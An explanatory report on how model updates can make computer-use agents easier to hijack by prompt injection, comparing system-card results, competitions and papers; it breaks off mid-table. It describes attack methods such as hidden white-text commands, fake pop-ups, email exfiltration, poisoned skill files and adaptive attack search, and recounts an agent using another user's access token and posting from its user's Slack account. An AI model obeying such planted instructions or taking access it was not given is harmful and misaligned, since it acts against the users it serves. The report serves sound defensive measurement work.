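# When a model update makes computer-use agents easier to hijack by prompt injection

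## What is prompt injection, and what counts as a regression?

Anthropic released the large language model Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. In several settings, it is easier to hijack through the material it reads than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, was. Anthropic's own *System Card* (2026) for the new model rates it "somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agentic contexts", with prompt injection as the example.

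A model is "agentic" when it opens web pages, reads mail, runs programs or clicks buttons on someone's behalf. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in content the model processes, meant to divert it from what its user asked.

### From the request to the diverted action

Suppose a shopper asks an agent to find the cheapest garden hose on a shop's website and put it in the basket. A stranger has hidden a line in a customer review on the product page, using white text on a white background. The line asks any AI assistant that reads the page to add a garden gnome to the order too. The shopper would never notice it, but the agent receives it along with the rest of the page's text. The injection succeeds if the agent adds the gnome as well as the hose, because the stranger has then steered the shopper's agent without access to the shopper's computer or password.

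The planted line is on the page whether or not the agent acts on it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a paper on detecting injections, likewise distinguishes the presence of an injection from the success of an attack. Resistance concerns success, and refers to how rarely the agent acts on the line after reading it.

In a post on browser agents that accompanied its earlier model Opus 4.5, Anthropic describes an attack that steals email. A user asks an agent to draft replies to meeting requests. One email in the inbox contains instructions in white text to forward messages with the word "confidential" to an outside address before writing the drafts, so the mail leaks while the user waits. Anthropic says two features make such attacks worse. First, one text on a public page or in a shared document can compromise any agent that processes it, so the attacker doesn't have to pick a victim.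 Second, the danger is greatest when the agent can both read private data and act for the user, because it can then send out what it has read.

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who wants something the developer trained the model to refuse and words the request to get past that training. When a third party plants an injection, the user is the victim, as *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (2025) notes. Simon Willison (2024), the software developer who had coined the term "prompt injection" two years earlier, complained that people kept using it to mean jailbreaking. By his test, as quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an attack is prompt injection only if the application has joined trusted and untrusted text together.

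The term is still used loosely. Pillar Security, a security vendor, points out that two standard threat catalogues, the OWASP list for language models and MITRE ATLAS, classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Anthropic's usage has also changed. Its October 2024 model card, in a passage Willison reproduced, defined the attack as the work of a "malicious user". By the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic had dropped the results for malicious users from this part of the testing and kept only those for indirect injections planted by third parties. Prompt injection scores from 2024 and 2026 may therefore measure different things.

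### Why the model has no boundary to enforce

A language model can follow instructions planted in a product review because it processes all its input as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts what comes next. The developer's standing instructions, the shopper's request and the shop's page all arrive in that sequence. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft, 2024) explains that the model cannot tell which stretch of text came from which source, and often treats a planted instruction as if the user had given it.

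Developers insert labels to separate the user's words from a tool's output, and they train models to give each a different level of authority. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

Databases show what a hard boundary between commands and data looks like. For years attackers typed commands in SQL, a database language, into web forms, and the databases behind the forms ran them. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the data so that the database never runs the data as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models have no place for such a fix because they only predict the next token. He prefers to call the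 model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security jargon, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Ordinary confused deputies can be repaired, but in his view designers of language models can only make such tricks succeed less often and limit the damage.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how models internally distinguish user text from other text, such as tool output. They wrapped identical passages in different labels (user, tool output and so on) and trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity which label a passage carried. Since the passages were the same, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. The researchers then applied them to text that sounded like a user but carried the tool label. In three of the models, the classifiers put the probability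 that this was user text at 79 to 88 per cent, which means the writing style had outweighed the label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where this confusion of roles was lowest to 70 per cent where it was highest. The most detailed case study used gpt-oss-20b, a model whose internals anyone can inspect, so applying the mechanism to Claude is a plausible inference.

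Yet most agents ignore most planted instructions. In one experiment by Ye and colleagues, plain injections succeeded in at most 2 per cent of trials against all but one of the models. This resistance comes from training. Anthropic says it uses reinforcement learning, in which it shows Claude injections embedded in simulated web content and rewards it for identifying them and refusing to comply.

Researchers disagree about what such training teaches a model. It might learn to recognise that a passage came from a web page, whatever its wording, or it might learn what known attacks look like. Only the first protects against an attack nobody has tried before, and Ye and colleagues argue that current defences rest largely on the second. They point to models that had near-perfect benchmark scores but that human attackers broke almost every time. Hines and colleagues offer more hopeful evidence,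 having cut the success rate of attacks on GPT models from over 50 per cent to under 2 per cent just by marking outside text more clearly. Some attacks can still succeed, however, and nothing in the way the model is built guarantees that the rate will stay that low.

A new version of a model can be easier to hijack than the last because resistance to prompt injection is a learned tendency. It is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, and the next round of training adjusts those weights for many purposes at once. A parameterised query, by contrast, keeps working after a database upgrade because the separation of commands from data is part of the design.

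### What an update changes

Those numbers are the model's weights. Developers set them first by pretraining, in which the network learns from a very large body of text, and then by post-training, which turns it into an assistant with particular habits. Anthropic says that Opus 4.8 went through "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" after pretraining. In describing that process, it does not say whether the model started from the same pretrained network as Opus 4.7. Developers save snapshots of the weights during training, and customers receive one of these snapshots. An update replaces one saved set of weights with another.

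An update often changes more than the model's weights. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, compared the standing instructions that Anthropic publishes for its Claude.ai chat service and found that Opus 4.7 came with a revised set in April 2026. Detectors and confirmation prompts around a model can change on the same day too. A company that runs the model inside its own software may get only the new weights, while someone using the developer's app gets all the changes together and cannot easily tell which one made the difference.

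### When a worse number means a worse model

In software, a regression is when an update breaks something that used to work. For prompt injection, it means that a new model version is measurably less resistant than the previous one when both are tested with the same planted instructions, the same tasks, the same safeguards, if any, and the same way of counting. If the old version acted on 5 of 1,000 planted instructions and the new one acts on 50 of the same 1,000, that is a regression, even if every rival product does worse.

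Opus 4.8 is in roughly that position. Anthropic ranks it as less robust than Opus 4.7 but more robust than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the competing frontier models it tested. The previous update, from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, had improved resistance to injections, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*. A customer who had watched only that update would have had reason to expect another improvement.

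The clearest evidence that a new model is easier to hijack comes from testing it with the same attack as the old one. For computer use, Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 with the automated attacker from its Opus 4.7 card. With the model reasoning before it acted and no safeguards in place, the share of attempts that succeeded rose from 0.46 per cent for Opus 4.7 to 7.14 per cent for Opus 4.8.

A stronger test can also make a model look easier to hijack when the model hasn't changed. Opus 4.8 scored close to zero on Anthropic's older automated browser test. The company then hired professional red-teamers, people who attack systems to find their weak points, and built a harder test set from what they found. On that set, 31.5 per cent of attempts succeeded against the same model, again with reasoning on and safeguards off. A reader who compared this figure with a near-zero one from an earlier card would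 wrongly conclude that the model had regressed. Anthropic's existing attack tool for the coding test had also stopped succeeding, so the company had a stronger attacker trained and warned readers not to compare the results with previous cards. It ran the new attacker on Opus 4.7 as well, so the two models can be compared fairly.

An outdated test misleads in the other direction by hiding regressions, because attacks that every model repels cannot reveal a decline. By the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic had retired one long-used benchmark because its models had scored at or near the best possible result for several releases.

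Safeguards can also change the attack success rate when the model stays the same. When Anthropic tested an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, in its browser extension, 13.8 per cent of attacks succeeded against the model alone, 10.7 per cent with the original safeguards and 2.0 per cent with improved ones. To users, the improved safeguards would have made Claude seem five times harder to hijack. Conversely, a developer who relaxed a detector because it kept interrupting legitimate work would let more attacks through, and users might blame the latest model.

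Opus 4.8's browser result without safeguards was 31.5 per cent in both the May and July cards. With safeguards and reasoning on, it was 0.5 per cent in May. In July, Anthropic reported 0.08 per cent with auto mode, a stronger set of safeguards that also blocks potentially dangerous actions before the agent carries them out. A reader who compared only the results with safeguards might credit the model with that improvement, or miss a real regression hidden by better safeguards.

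### Four surfaces and one document

Anthropic tests agents on four surfaces, or kinds of environment: tool use, coding, computer use and browser use. In tool use, the model calls functions provided by a programmer, such as an inbox search, and receives the results. A coding agent reads a software project's files and runs commands. In computer use, the model works a graphical interface as a person would, receiving screenshots and returning clicks and keystrokes. Anthropic introduced this ability with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its *Developing a computer use model* explains it. Browser use is limited to web pages, which the agent may receive as screenshots or text. The gnome request could reach an agent on any of these surfaces, as a line in a returned record, a comment in a file or pale text on a screen.

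A good result on one surface is weak evidence of a good result on another. VentureBeat reported from the Opus 4.6 system card that no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a coding environment, while a single attempt in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time with reasoning on and no safeguards. The article presents these as the same attack in two settings, which is probably too simple. The Opus 4.8 card, at least, uses separate scenarios for the two surfaces, 40 for coding and 14 for computer use, so a gap between them partly reflects differences in the tests.

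A system card, which some developers call a model card, reports the results of a model's evaluations at release. Anthropic publishes one with each major model and runs most of the tests itself, with some outside help. About nine of the more than 240 pages in the Opus 4.8 card cover prompt injection. For coding, computer use and browser use, those pages compare the old and new models' results with and without safeguards.

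## Why are agents that operate a computer exposed?

A computer-use agent works in a loop. A program takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the user's request. The model reasons about what the screen shows and replies with an action, such as clicking a certain point or typing text. The program carries out the action and takes a new screenshot. In the notation of *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the agent receives an observation oₜ at step t and chooses an action aₜ, which brings the computer into a new state sₜ₊₁. The loop ends when the agent declares the task finished or impossible, or when it reaches a step limit (15 in the paper's experiments).

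*SnapGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting injections in screenshots, lists what the model receives at each step: a prompt p, containing the developer's standing instructions and the user's request; a history hₜ of earlier screenshots and actions; and the current screenshot xₜ. The model maps all three to the next action. Untrusted content enters through xₜ and, if the developer keeps old screenshots in the history, stays in hₜ. If the shopper's agent sees the line about the garden gnome on a product page at step 3, the line would then still be part of its input at the checkout at step 9.

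Attackers can place malicious content on an agent's screen in several ways. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) mentions advertising banners that imitate pop-ups, malicious links in the interface and hostile text in a page's layout. *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024) adds that an attacker can buy an advertising slot or email a clickable image. So an agent can encounter an attack even on a reputable site that its user chose.

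### The task and the attack share one picture

When a model is connected to an inbox search, the results come back in their own field, which the programmer can label as outside text. A screenshot is harder to label because a single image can contain the browser's address bar, a shop's buttons, a warning from the operating system and a stranger's advertisement. The agent has to act on some of these and not others, and someone has to work out which parts are untrusted before a developer can mark them.

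The mixing may continue inside the model. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) planted commands in documents, then blocked the rest of a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, from reading the positions that held the command. For a command to add a marker to the answer, this cut the success rate from 91 per cent to zero when the document was text, but only from 53 to 47 per cent when it was an image of a page. To stop the command in the image, the researchers had to block the whole page. The model's image-processing part had apparently spread the command across its representation of the page.

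Injected commands can be less effective as images than as text, though. In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues gave six models the same documents and commands in both forms. On all six, commands to add a marker or reformat the answer worked less often as page images. For adding a marker, the success rate fell from 78 per cent with text to zero with images on GPT-5-nano, and from 94 to 47 per cent on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Failure to read the images doesn't explain the whole gap. In a follow-up test, Gemini could transcribe and identify more than 90 per cent of these image commands but carried out far fewer.

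The protection is inconsistent. Qwen still obeyed 78 per cent of image commands to replace its whole answer. When the attacker could try eight wordings, most of the gap between text and images disappeared on Qwen and Gemini for commands to add to the answer or reformat it, but not on GPT-5-nano. Larger type and sharper images also made some attacks on Qwen succeed more often, and an agent needs sharp images to find small buttons. The models answered questions about documents and did not operate a computer, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about computer use.

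### What a text filter misses

Many injection detectors read text, but a screenshot-based agent works from the page as drawn on the screen. If an advertiser's image contains written instructions, the agent can read them, but a text filter that checks the page's HTML won't find them. *WAInjectBench* (2025), which compares detectors for web agents, sorts them by whether they take text or images and builds a separate set of images to test the second kind.

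Text can also be in a page's HTML but invisible in a screenshot, such as white text on a white background. Written that way, the gnome line could divert an agent that reads the page's text but not one that only looks at the screen. To divert the second agent, the stranger would have to make the line visible.

*SusBench* (2025) tested agents on manipulative web design rather than injections, and found that the tricks they missed depended on how they received the page. Agents that received HTML elements along with screenshots coped better with pop-up adverts whose close button was hard to spot. Agents that received only screenshots did better with adverts disguised as ordinary content, and their avoidance rate was almost 40 per cent higher. In one example, the HTML-reading agent received a labelled outline of a button that left out the word "Advertisement" printed above it.

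### Dialogs that normally want a click

A box with an OK button looks normal on a computer, unlike a sentence in a product review that addresses an AI assistant, which is odd enough that a model can learn to distrust it. Computers routinely show update notices, cookie banners and permission requests, and often the work can't continue until someone clicks, so an agent that ignored every dialog would get stuck.

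Everyday interruptions can disrupt these agents even when no attacker is involved. Sun and colleagues added nine kinds of disturbance, such as pop-ups, changes of screen resolution and login checks, to a standard set of desktop tasks. The open agent UI-TARS-1.5-7B sometimes clicked a pop-up even though the button it needed was visible. When a login check appeared, it kept trying to work although it didn't know the password.

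To see how an attacker could exploit such agents, Zhang and colleagues tested five leading models in 2024 on 50 easy desktop tasks and 72 easy web tasks. They drew a fake pop-up on the screen whenever there was room for one. It contained a short summary of the user's request, an instruction to click and an OK label. On average, the agents clicked on it in 86 per cent of the steps where it appeared, and their success at the tasks fell by 47 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from desktop screenshots, clicked every time. Telling GPT-4 Turbo in its standing instructions to ignore pop-ups made no real difference.

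The words in the box prompted the clicks, since GPT-4 Turbo clicked on a blank box only 2.4 per cent of the time in the desktop screenshot test. The 86 per cent is a share of steps rather than of tasks, and a click had no further effect. By default the attacker knew what the user had asked for, which a real advertiser would not. When the researchers replaced the summary with a guess at the request, the rate in the same desktop test fell from 93 to 54 per cent. A generic virus warning, which needs no knowledge of the user, still drew clicks in 90 per cent of steps there, but in only 1 per cent on the web tasks with GPT-4o.

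Agents still fell for malicious pop-ups a year later. *WAREX* (2025) tested one on three web agents over 112 tasks, and the best of them clicked it 87 per cent of the time. Some newer models do much better. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) describes a fake dialog that demanded authorisation before the agent could change a list of favourites. Claude Opus 4.5 called it suspicious and used the ordinary menu instead, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 took it for a real security check and decided to click.

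In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) reran pop-up attacks from an earlier benchmark, VPI-Bench, on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The agents tried to comply in 1 of 30 episodes, and in 5 of 20 when the malicious text was part of the page's own content. The samples are small, but these two models seem to mostly resist the original form of the pop-up attack, which nearly always worked in 2024. A more carefully worded attack may still succeed.

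### What a hijacked agent can reach

An agent that operates someone's browser usually has access to accounts where that person is already signed in. When the agent clicks a button, the bank or mail provider can't easily tell who decided on the click. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, and here the agent can misuse the privileges of a whole desktop. A tool-use agent that can only search an inbox can't send mail even if hijacked, but an agent with the same inbox open on screen can send, delete and forward messages because the interface offers those actions.

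There is less direct evidence on this point than on pop-ups. In most of the five episodes where Saban's agents tried to follow text in the page, they headed for an address where data would leak. Login walls in the test environment limited what they could do, but some of those walls would be missing in a browser where the user was already logged in.

Agents can also find and use credentials they were not given. In one case in Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, an employee asked the model to submit a code change on GitHub without having logged it in. The model searched the system, found an access token, identified it as another user's, and used it. In another case, it found a token for the messaging service Slack and posted in a public channel from its user's account. Neither case involved prompt injection, but a hijacked agent that behaved this way would put at risk accounts that its user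 had never given it access to.

Both incidents involved software work, and an agent can have wide powers without a graphical interface. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that did everything through one typed command per turn, including reading files, installing packages and contacting other computers. Such a coding agent can do as much harm as one that uses a mouse. A graphical interface also lets an agent use the many services that offer no other way in, such as a booking site or an office's approval form.

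### Many steps, many chances

An agent reads more pages during a longer task, and any of them may contain an attack. Suppose an agent has an independent 1 per cent chance of obeying each planted instruction it reads. After 50 such instructions, the probability that it has obeyed at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent.

An agent's risk of being hijacked grows over the steps of a task, although the steps aren't independent. In one test, Zhang and colleagues reminded the agent at every step to ignore pop-ups, and slightly reworded the pop-up to get round the reminder. The agent clicked in 10.4 per cent of steps and at least once in 44 per cent of tasks. If the steps had been independent, the chance of at least one click in a 15-step task would have been about 81 per cent. The agent is probably less easily distracted in some tasks than in others, and not all tasks run for 15 steps.

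Nguyen and colleagues found that, across 19 models working in a terminal, those that took more steps in undisturbed runs were also hijacked more often (a correlation of about 0.50). Within a single model, however, longer runs were not hijacked more often than shorter ones (about 0.00), so a long task does not seem to make a model less resistant. This doesn't refute the calculation above, because their basic set-up plants an instruction in one place per run, however long the run is. On the open web, an agent can encounter more attacks during a longer run.

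### Is the graphical interface the weakest surface?

The largest test across surfaces does not support the idea that agents are easiest to hijack when they use a computer, although the reasons above make it plausible. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models for a share of $40,000 in prizes.

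The organisers wrote 41 scenarios, of which 18 were for tool use, 15 for coding and 8 for computer use. In each, the participant wrote the text for one spot in something the agent was about to read, such as an email, a code comment or the sidebar of a web page. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew which harmful action they had to make the agent take. The agent then had one turn. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it.

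By that standard, 4.82 per cent of attempts succeeded in tool use, 3.13 per cent in computer use and 2.51 per cent in coding. This ranking is uncertain. Three of the 13 models can't process images and weren't tested on the computer-use scenarios, so the three rates cover different sets of models. Participants also chose which models and scenarios to attack, and some were far more skilled than others. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that coding had the lowest rate because they built its scenarios from real transcripts, which may resemble the models' safety training data.

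Two models departed from the overall order by being more vulnerable in computer use than in tool use. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 16.2 per cent of attempts in computer use and 8.9 per cent in tool use. For Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model overall, the rates were 1.1 and 0.6 per cent. The paper names Opus 4.5 as the only model for which tool use was not the weakest surface, but its figures show that this was also true of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The difference for Opus 4.5 is based on few cases, since its overall rate of 0.5 per cent in 12,000 attempts comes to about 60 successful attacks across all surfaces.

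The competition also left out much of what makes computer use risky. Each attempt lasted one turn, so the results don't include any risk that long tasks add, and the harmful action was always close to the work the agent was already doing. The rates measure how often an agent obeys a planted instruction once it has reached the page containing it.

By contrast, VentureBeat reported from the Opus 4.6 card that attacks never succeeded in coding, while a single attempt in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6 per cent of the graphical scenarios, again without safeguards and with thinking (Anthropic's name for the mode in which the model reasons before acting) turned on.

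The card gives good reason to doubt that the coding and computer-use tests used comparable attackers. Both used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which refines its attacks as it goes. But Opus 4.5 with thinking on had already reduced the attack success rate on the original computer-use test to zero, so Anthropic asked Gray Swan for a stronger version for computer use. The card doesn't mention a stronger version for coding. It says that the computer-use attacker was optimised against Claude, in simplified scenarios where the model can always find the injection, and that success rates in real use would probably be lower.

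The card also gives results from the original computer-use attacker, which allow a fairer comparison. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeded when no safeguards were in place.

| Model | Coding | Computer use, original attacker | Computer use, stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, thinking on | 0 | 0 | 78.6 |
| Opus 4.6, thinking off | 0 | 7.14 | 85.7 |
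| Opus 4.5, thinking on | 10.0 | 0 | 78.6 |
| Opus 4.5, thinking off | 17.5 | 28.6 | 85.7 |

Against the original attacker, Opus 4.6 with thinking on was equally resistant on both surfaces, and Opus 4.5 with thinking on was less resistant in coding. The large gap between surfaces appears only with the stronger attacker, and not for every model. With thinking off, the older Sonnet 4.5 was hijacked on 31.6 per cent of first attempts in coding and 19.0 per cent in the graphical interface, where it faced the stronger attacker. The 78.6 per cent is therefore good evidence that a well-prepared attacker can hijack Opus 4.6 through a screen, but weak evidence that an equally well-prepared one would have failed in coding.

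Saban found a large gap in the opposite direction, with coding agents more exposed than browser agents. In the browser, none of 140 valid multi-step attacks succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. When the same models worked as coding agents and loaded "skill files", documents that tell an agent how to do a job, malicious instructions in those files succeeded in up to 100 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.6 and 79 per cent on GPT-5.4. Averaged over the methods of attack, the rates were 33.3 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 and 66.8 per cent for GPT-5.4. Part of the gap may come from the kind of document, since agents are meant to follow skill files, which makes malicious instructions much easier to hide there than in a web page.

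The zero in the browser should be read as cautiously as the zero in coding. Saban wrote the attacks by hand from descriptions in earlier papers, and the one automated attacker he added had at most five tries at each combination of task and attack. He suspects that the high success rates in the literature come from machine-optimised wording, and the results of the two Shade versions fit that view.

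### How much comes from the surface and how much from the model

The surface an agent works on largely determines how many planted instructions it meets and what an attacker gains when one works. A signed-in desktop exposes the agent to many such instructions and gives a successful attacker a lot of access. How often the agent follows them depends more on the model. In the competition, the rates for the three surfaces differed by less than a factor of two, while in computer use alone Gemini 2.5 Pro followed them about 15 times as often as Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability, which had only a weak and statistically insignificant link with resistance.

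Saban also varied Sonnet 4.6's standing instructions. None of the attacks in that 24-episode test worked, even when the instructions told the model to follow any notice it saw on a page, so the resistance must have come from the model's weights.

The two influences aren't fully separate, because a model can be weak on a surface that its training covered badly. Saban thinks that browser attacks fail because developers have trained hardest against them. Anthropic found Opus 4.5 and 4.6 unusually willing to help with misuse in graphical interfaces, which suggests that safety training carries over imperfectly to those interfaces. If so, some of the weakness that seems to come from the surface comes from a gap in training, which the next version could narrow or widen. An update that changes only the model can raise the share of planted instructions the agent obeys, even though the agent still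 sees the same advertisements and has the same accounts open.

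## How is resistance to prompt injection measured?

Testers check whether an update has made an agent easier to hijack by planting instructions where the agent will read them and counting how often it obeys. The percentage they report depends on which total they divide that count by.

Suppose a tester writes 100 scenarios, each pairing a user's request, such as buying the hose, with an attacker's goal, such as adding the gnome, and makes 10 attempts at each. If 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, the attack success rate per attempt is 5 per cent. If 20 of the scenarios have at least one success, the rate per scenario is 20 per cent. The rate per scenario depends on how many attempts the attacker gets, so researchers also call it success within k attempts (here k = 10), or ASR@k.

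The rate per attempt estimates how likely an agent is to obey a single planted instruction it encounters. Success within k attempts is a better measure of the risk from a determined attacker, who can send a new email every day until one works. The gap between two models can look very different depending on which measure is used. In Gray Swan's public competition, Dziemian and colleagues found that 0.5 per cent of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 17-fold difference. But participants succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Gemini in all 37, which is less than three times as many.

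The measured success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants in the competition could try an attack, see the agent's response and then decide whether to submit it for judging. They made 271,588 tries and 67,634 submissions, of which 8,648 succeeded. The published rates are based on tries, which gives an overall success rate of 3.2 per cent. Counting only submissions raises it to 12.8 per cent.

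The definition of a successful attack also varies. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of tries, but its official rate was 8.5 per cent because the organisers counted only those in which its reply also met other conditions, chiefly that it gave the user no sign of the attack.

### From one attempt to many

If every attempt has the same probability p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the probability that all k of them fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

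1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 1 per cent and k = 50, this gives the 39 per cent calculated earlier for an agent that reads 50 planted instructions.

Measured success rates are often well below those the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports on a Gray Swan benchmark in which a single strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7 per cent of cases. The formula therefore predicts a success rate of 38 per cent within 10 attempts and 99 per cent within 100, but the measured rates were 33.6 and 63 per cent.

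The likely reason is that a model is weaker in some scenarios than in others. Imagine 100 scenarios in which every attack works in 5 and no attack works in the other 95. The success rate is 5 per cent both per attempt and per scenario, however many times the attacker tries. If every scenario instead had the same 5 per cent chance per attempt, the attacker would succeed in 99.4 per cent of them within 100 attempts. The chance of at least one success in k attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, is a concave function of p for k > 1, so its average over scenarios with unequal p is lower than its value at the average p.

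Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 gives an extreme example of successes concentrated in one scenario. Its computer-use test made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, with thinking on and no safeguards, and 0.54 per cent of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, or about 15. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, about 66 per cent of the scenarios would be expected to break at least once. Only one did, or 7 per cent, and the model was fairly easy to hijack there, with about 15 successes in 200 attempts.

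Attempts aren't independent either. An attacker who learns from failures should do better on the hundredth attempt than on the first, while one who keeps rewording a bad idea may never succeed. In the competition, successes against most models rose steadily with the number of attempts. Against several, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, they rose faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues think participants may have found an effective strategy at that point and reused it.

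Testers have to measure success within 100 attempts directly, because they can't calculate it reliably from the single-attempt rate. Which of two versions is easier to hijack can also depend on the number of attempts. In Anthropic's May 2026 coding test, attacks on Opus 4.8 with thinking on succeeded three times as often as attacks on Opus 4.7 on a single attempt, but no more often within 200.

### Replaying old attacks

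The easiest way to compare two versions is to try the same fixed set of attacks on both. Much of the industry has used the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark for this. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the competition that produced it, which Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025 with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make 22 models break their rules in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 of the attempts worked. The organisers picked up to five good attacks for each pairing of a model and a scenario, 4,700 in total, and replayed them against 19 models. The models broke their rules in 20 to 60 per cent of scenarios with one attack per scenario, and most were close to 100 per cent with ten.

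A set like this can test a new model only if attacks transfer, meaning that attacks developed against one model also work on others. The organisers found that many did. Attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones, and models from the same developer shared weaknesses. For Anthropic's system cards, Gray Swan selected attacks that had worked on several models and measured how often they succeeded within 1, 10 and 100 attempts in 19 scenarios, all of them tool use.

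For the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic used only the indirect attacks from this set. In the original competition, 27.1 per cent of indirect attacks succeeded, compared with 5.7 per cent of direct attacks, where the attacker is the user. Scores based only on indirect attacks therefore can't be compared with scores that mix the two types.

When two versions face identical attacks under identical settings, any difference beyond chance must come from the model. But replaying old attacks can only reveal weaknesses that some earlier model already had. Selecting attacks that transfer between models probably makes this worse, since it keeps attacks on weaknesses that many models share and discards those that work on only one. Transferred attacks are therefore poorly suited to finding a weakness that an update creates and only the new model has.

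How hard a set of attacks is to resist also depends on which models the attackers practised on. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from their competition on 15 models. None of the attacks that had succeeded against the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, although between 25 and 64 per cent worked on the more vulnerable models. Of the 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5, between 44 and 81 per cent worked on each of the other models. A benchmark built mostly from attacks on weak models would therefore make any strong model look almost immune.

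By July 2026, Anthropic had replaced ART with a newer benchmark that Gray Swan built with the British and American government institutes and several developers. It grew out of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, but has 28 new scenarios. Participants in these scenarios tried to make frontier models do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or spending the user's money. Gray Swan removed duplicates and kept 1,130 attacks that transferred well, about 40 per scenario. The benchmark reports attack success within 1, 10 and 15 attempts.

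The new set is better than ART for testing computer-use agents because it includes graphical interfaces, which ART didn't. It also distinguishes better between strong models after only a few attempts. But it is still a fixed set and will become outdated as ART did, so Dziemian and colleagues intend to hold new competitions every quarter.

### Why a fixed test can mislead

In late 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested whether defences that resist fixed attacks also resist attacks adapted to them (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). They took 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the success rate rose above 90 per cent for most of the 12.

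One of the defences was spotlighting, which marks text that comes from outside sources. Hines and colleagues had used it to cut the success rate of attacks on GPT models to under 2 per cent. Nasr and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated office and banking tasks. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injections, the success rate rose from 2 per cent with the fixed attacks to 96 per cent with the adaptive search.

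In each round of the search, a language model proposes variations on an attack, and the program tries them on the target and scores the responses. The next round starts from the best variations. Developers usually design or train a defence with known attacks in mind, so a benchmark of known attacks mostly tests whether the defence stops the attacks it was built to stop. The search moves on to new variations as soon as those attacks stop working.

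Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selection of scenarios and defences that both the participants and the automated search had tried, the search succeeded in 69 per cent of cases and the participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them. A model that resists an automated attacker may therefore still be vulnerable to human attackers.

In these experiments, the researchers deliberately gave the attacker plenty of computing power to find out whether a defence could be broken at all. Most of the defences they broke were additions to an ordinary model, such as extra wording in the prompt or a separate detector. The experiments don't measure how much a fixed test overstates the resistance of a frontier model whose developer has spent years training it against injections.

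*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, November 2026) partly answers this question with an automated attacker built around a catalogue of 132 ways to phrase an injection, grouped into 34 techniques. For each scenario, a language model writes one attack of each kind. A second model call diagnoses why the unsuccessful attacks failed, and the language model uses that diagnosis to rewrite them. The attacker needs no training and no access to the target's internals.

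Damianakis and Psounis ran it on AgentDojo against two current models, the open Qwen3.6-35B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. The table shows the percentage of scenarios (about 950 for Qwen and 97 for Haiku) in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Attack | Most attempts per scenario | Qwen3.6-35B | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's fixed attack | 1 | 10.4 | 4.1 |
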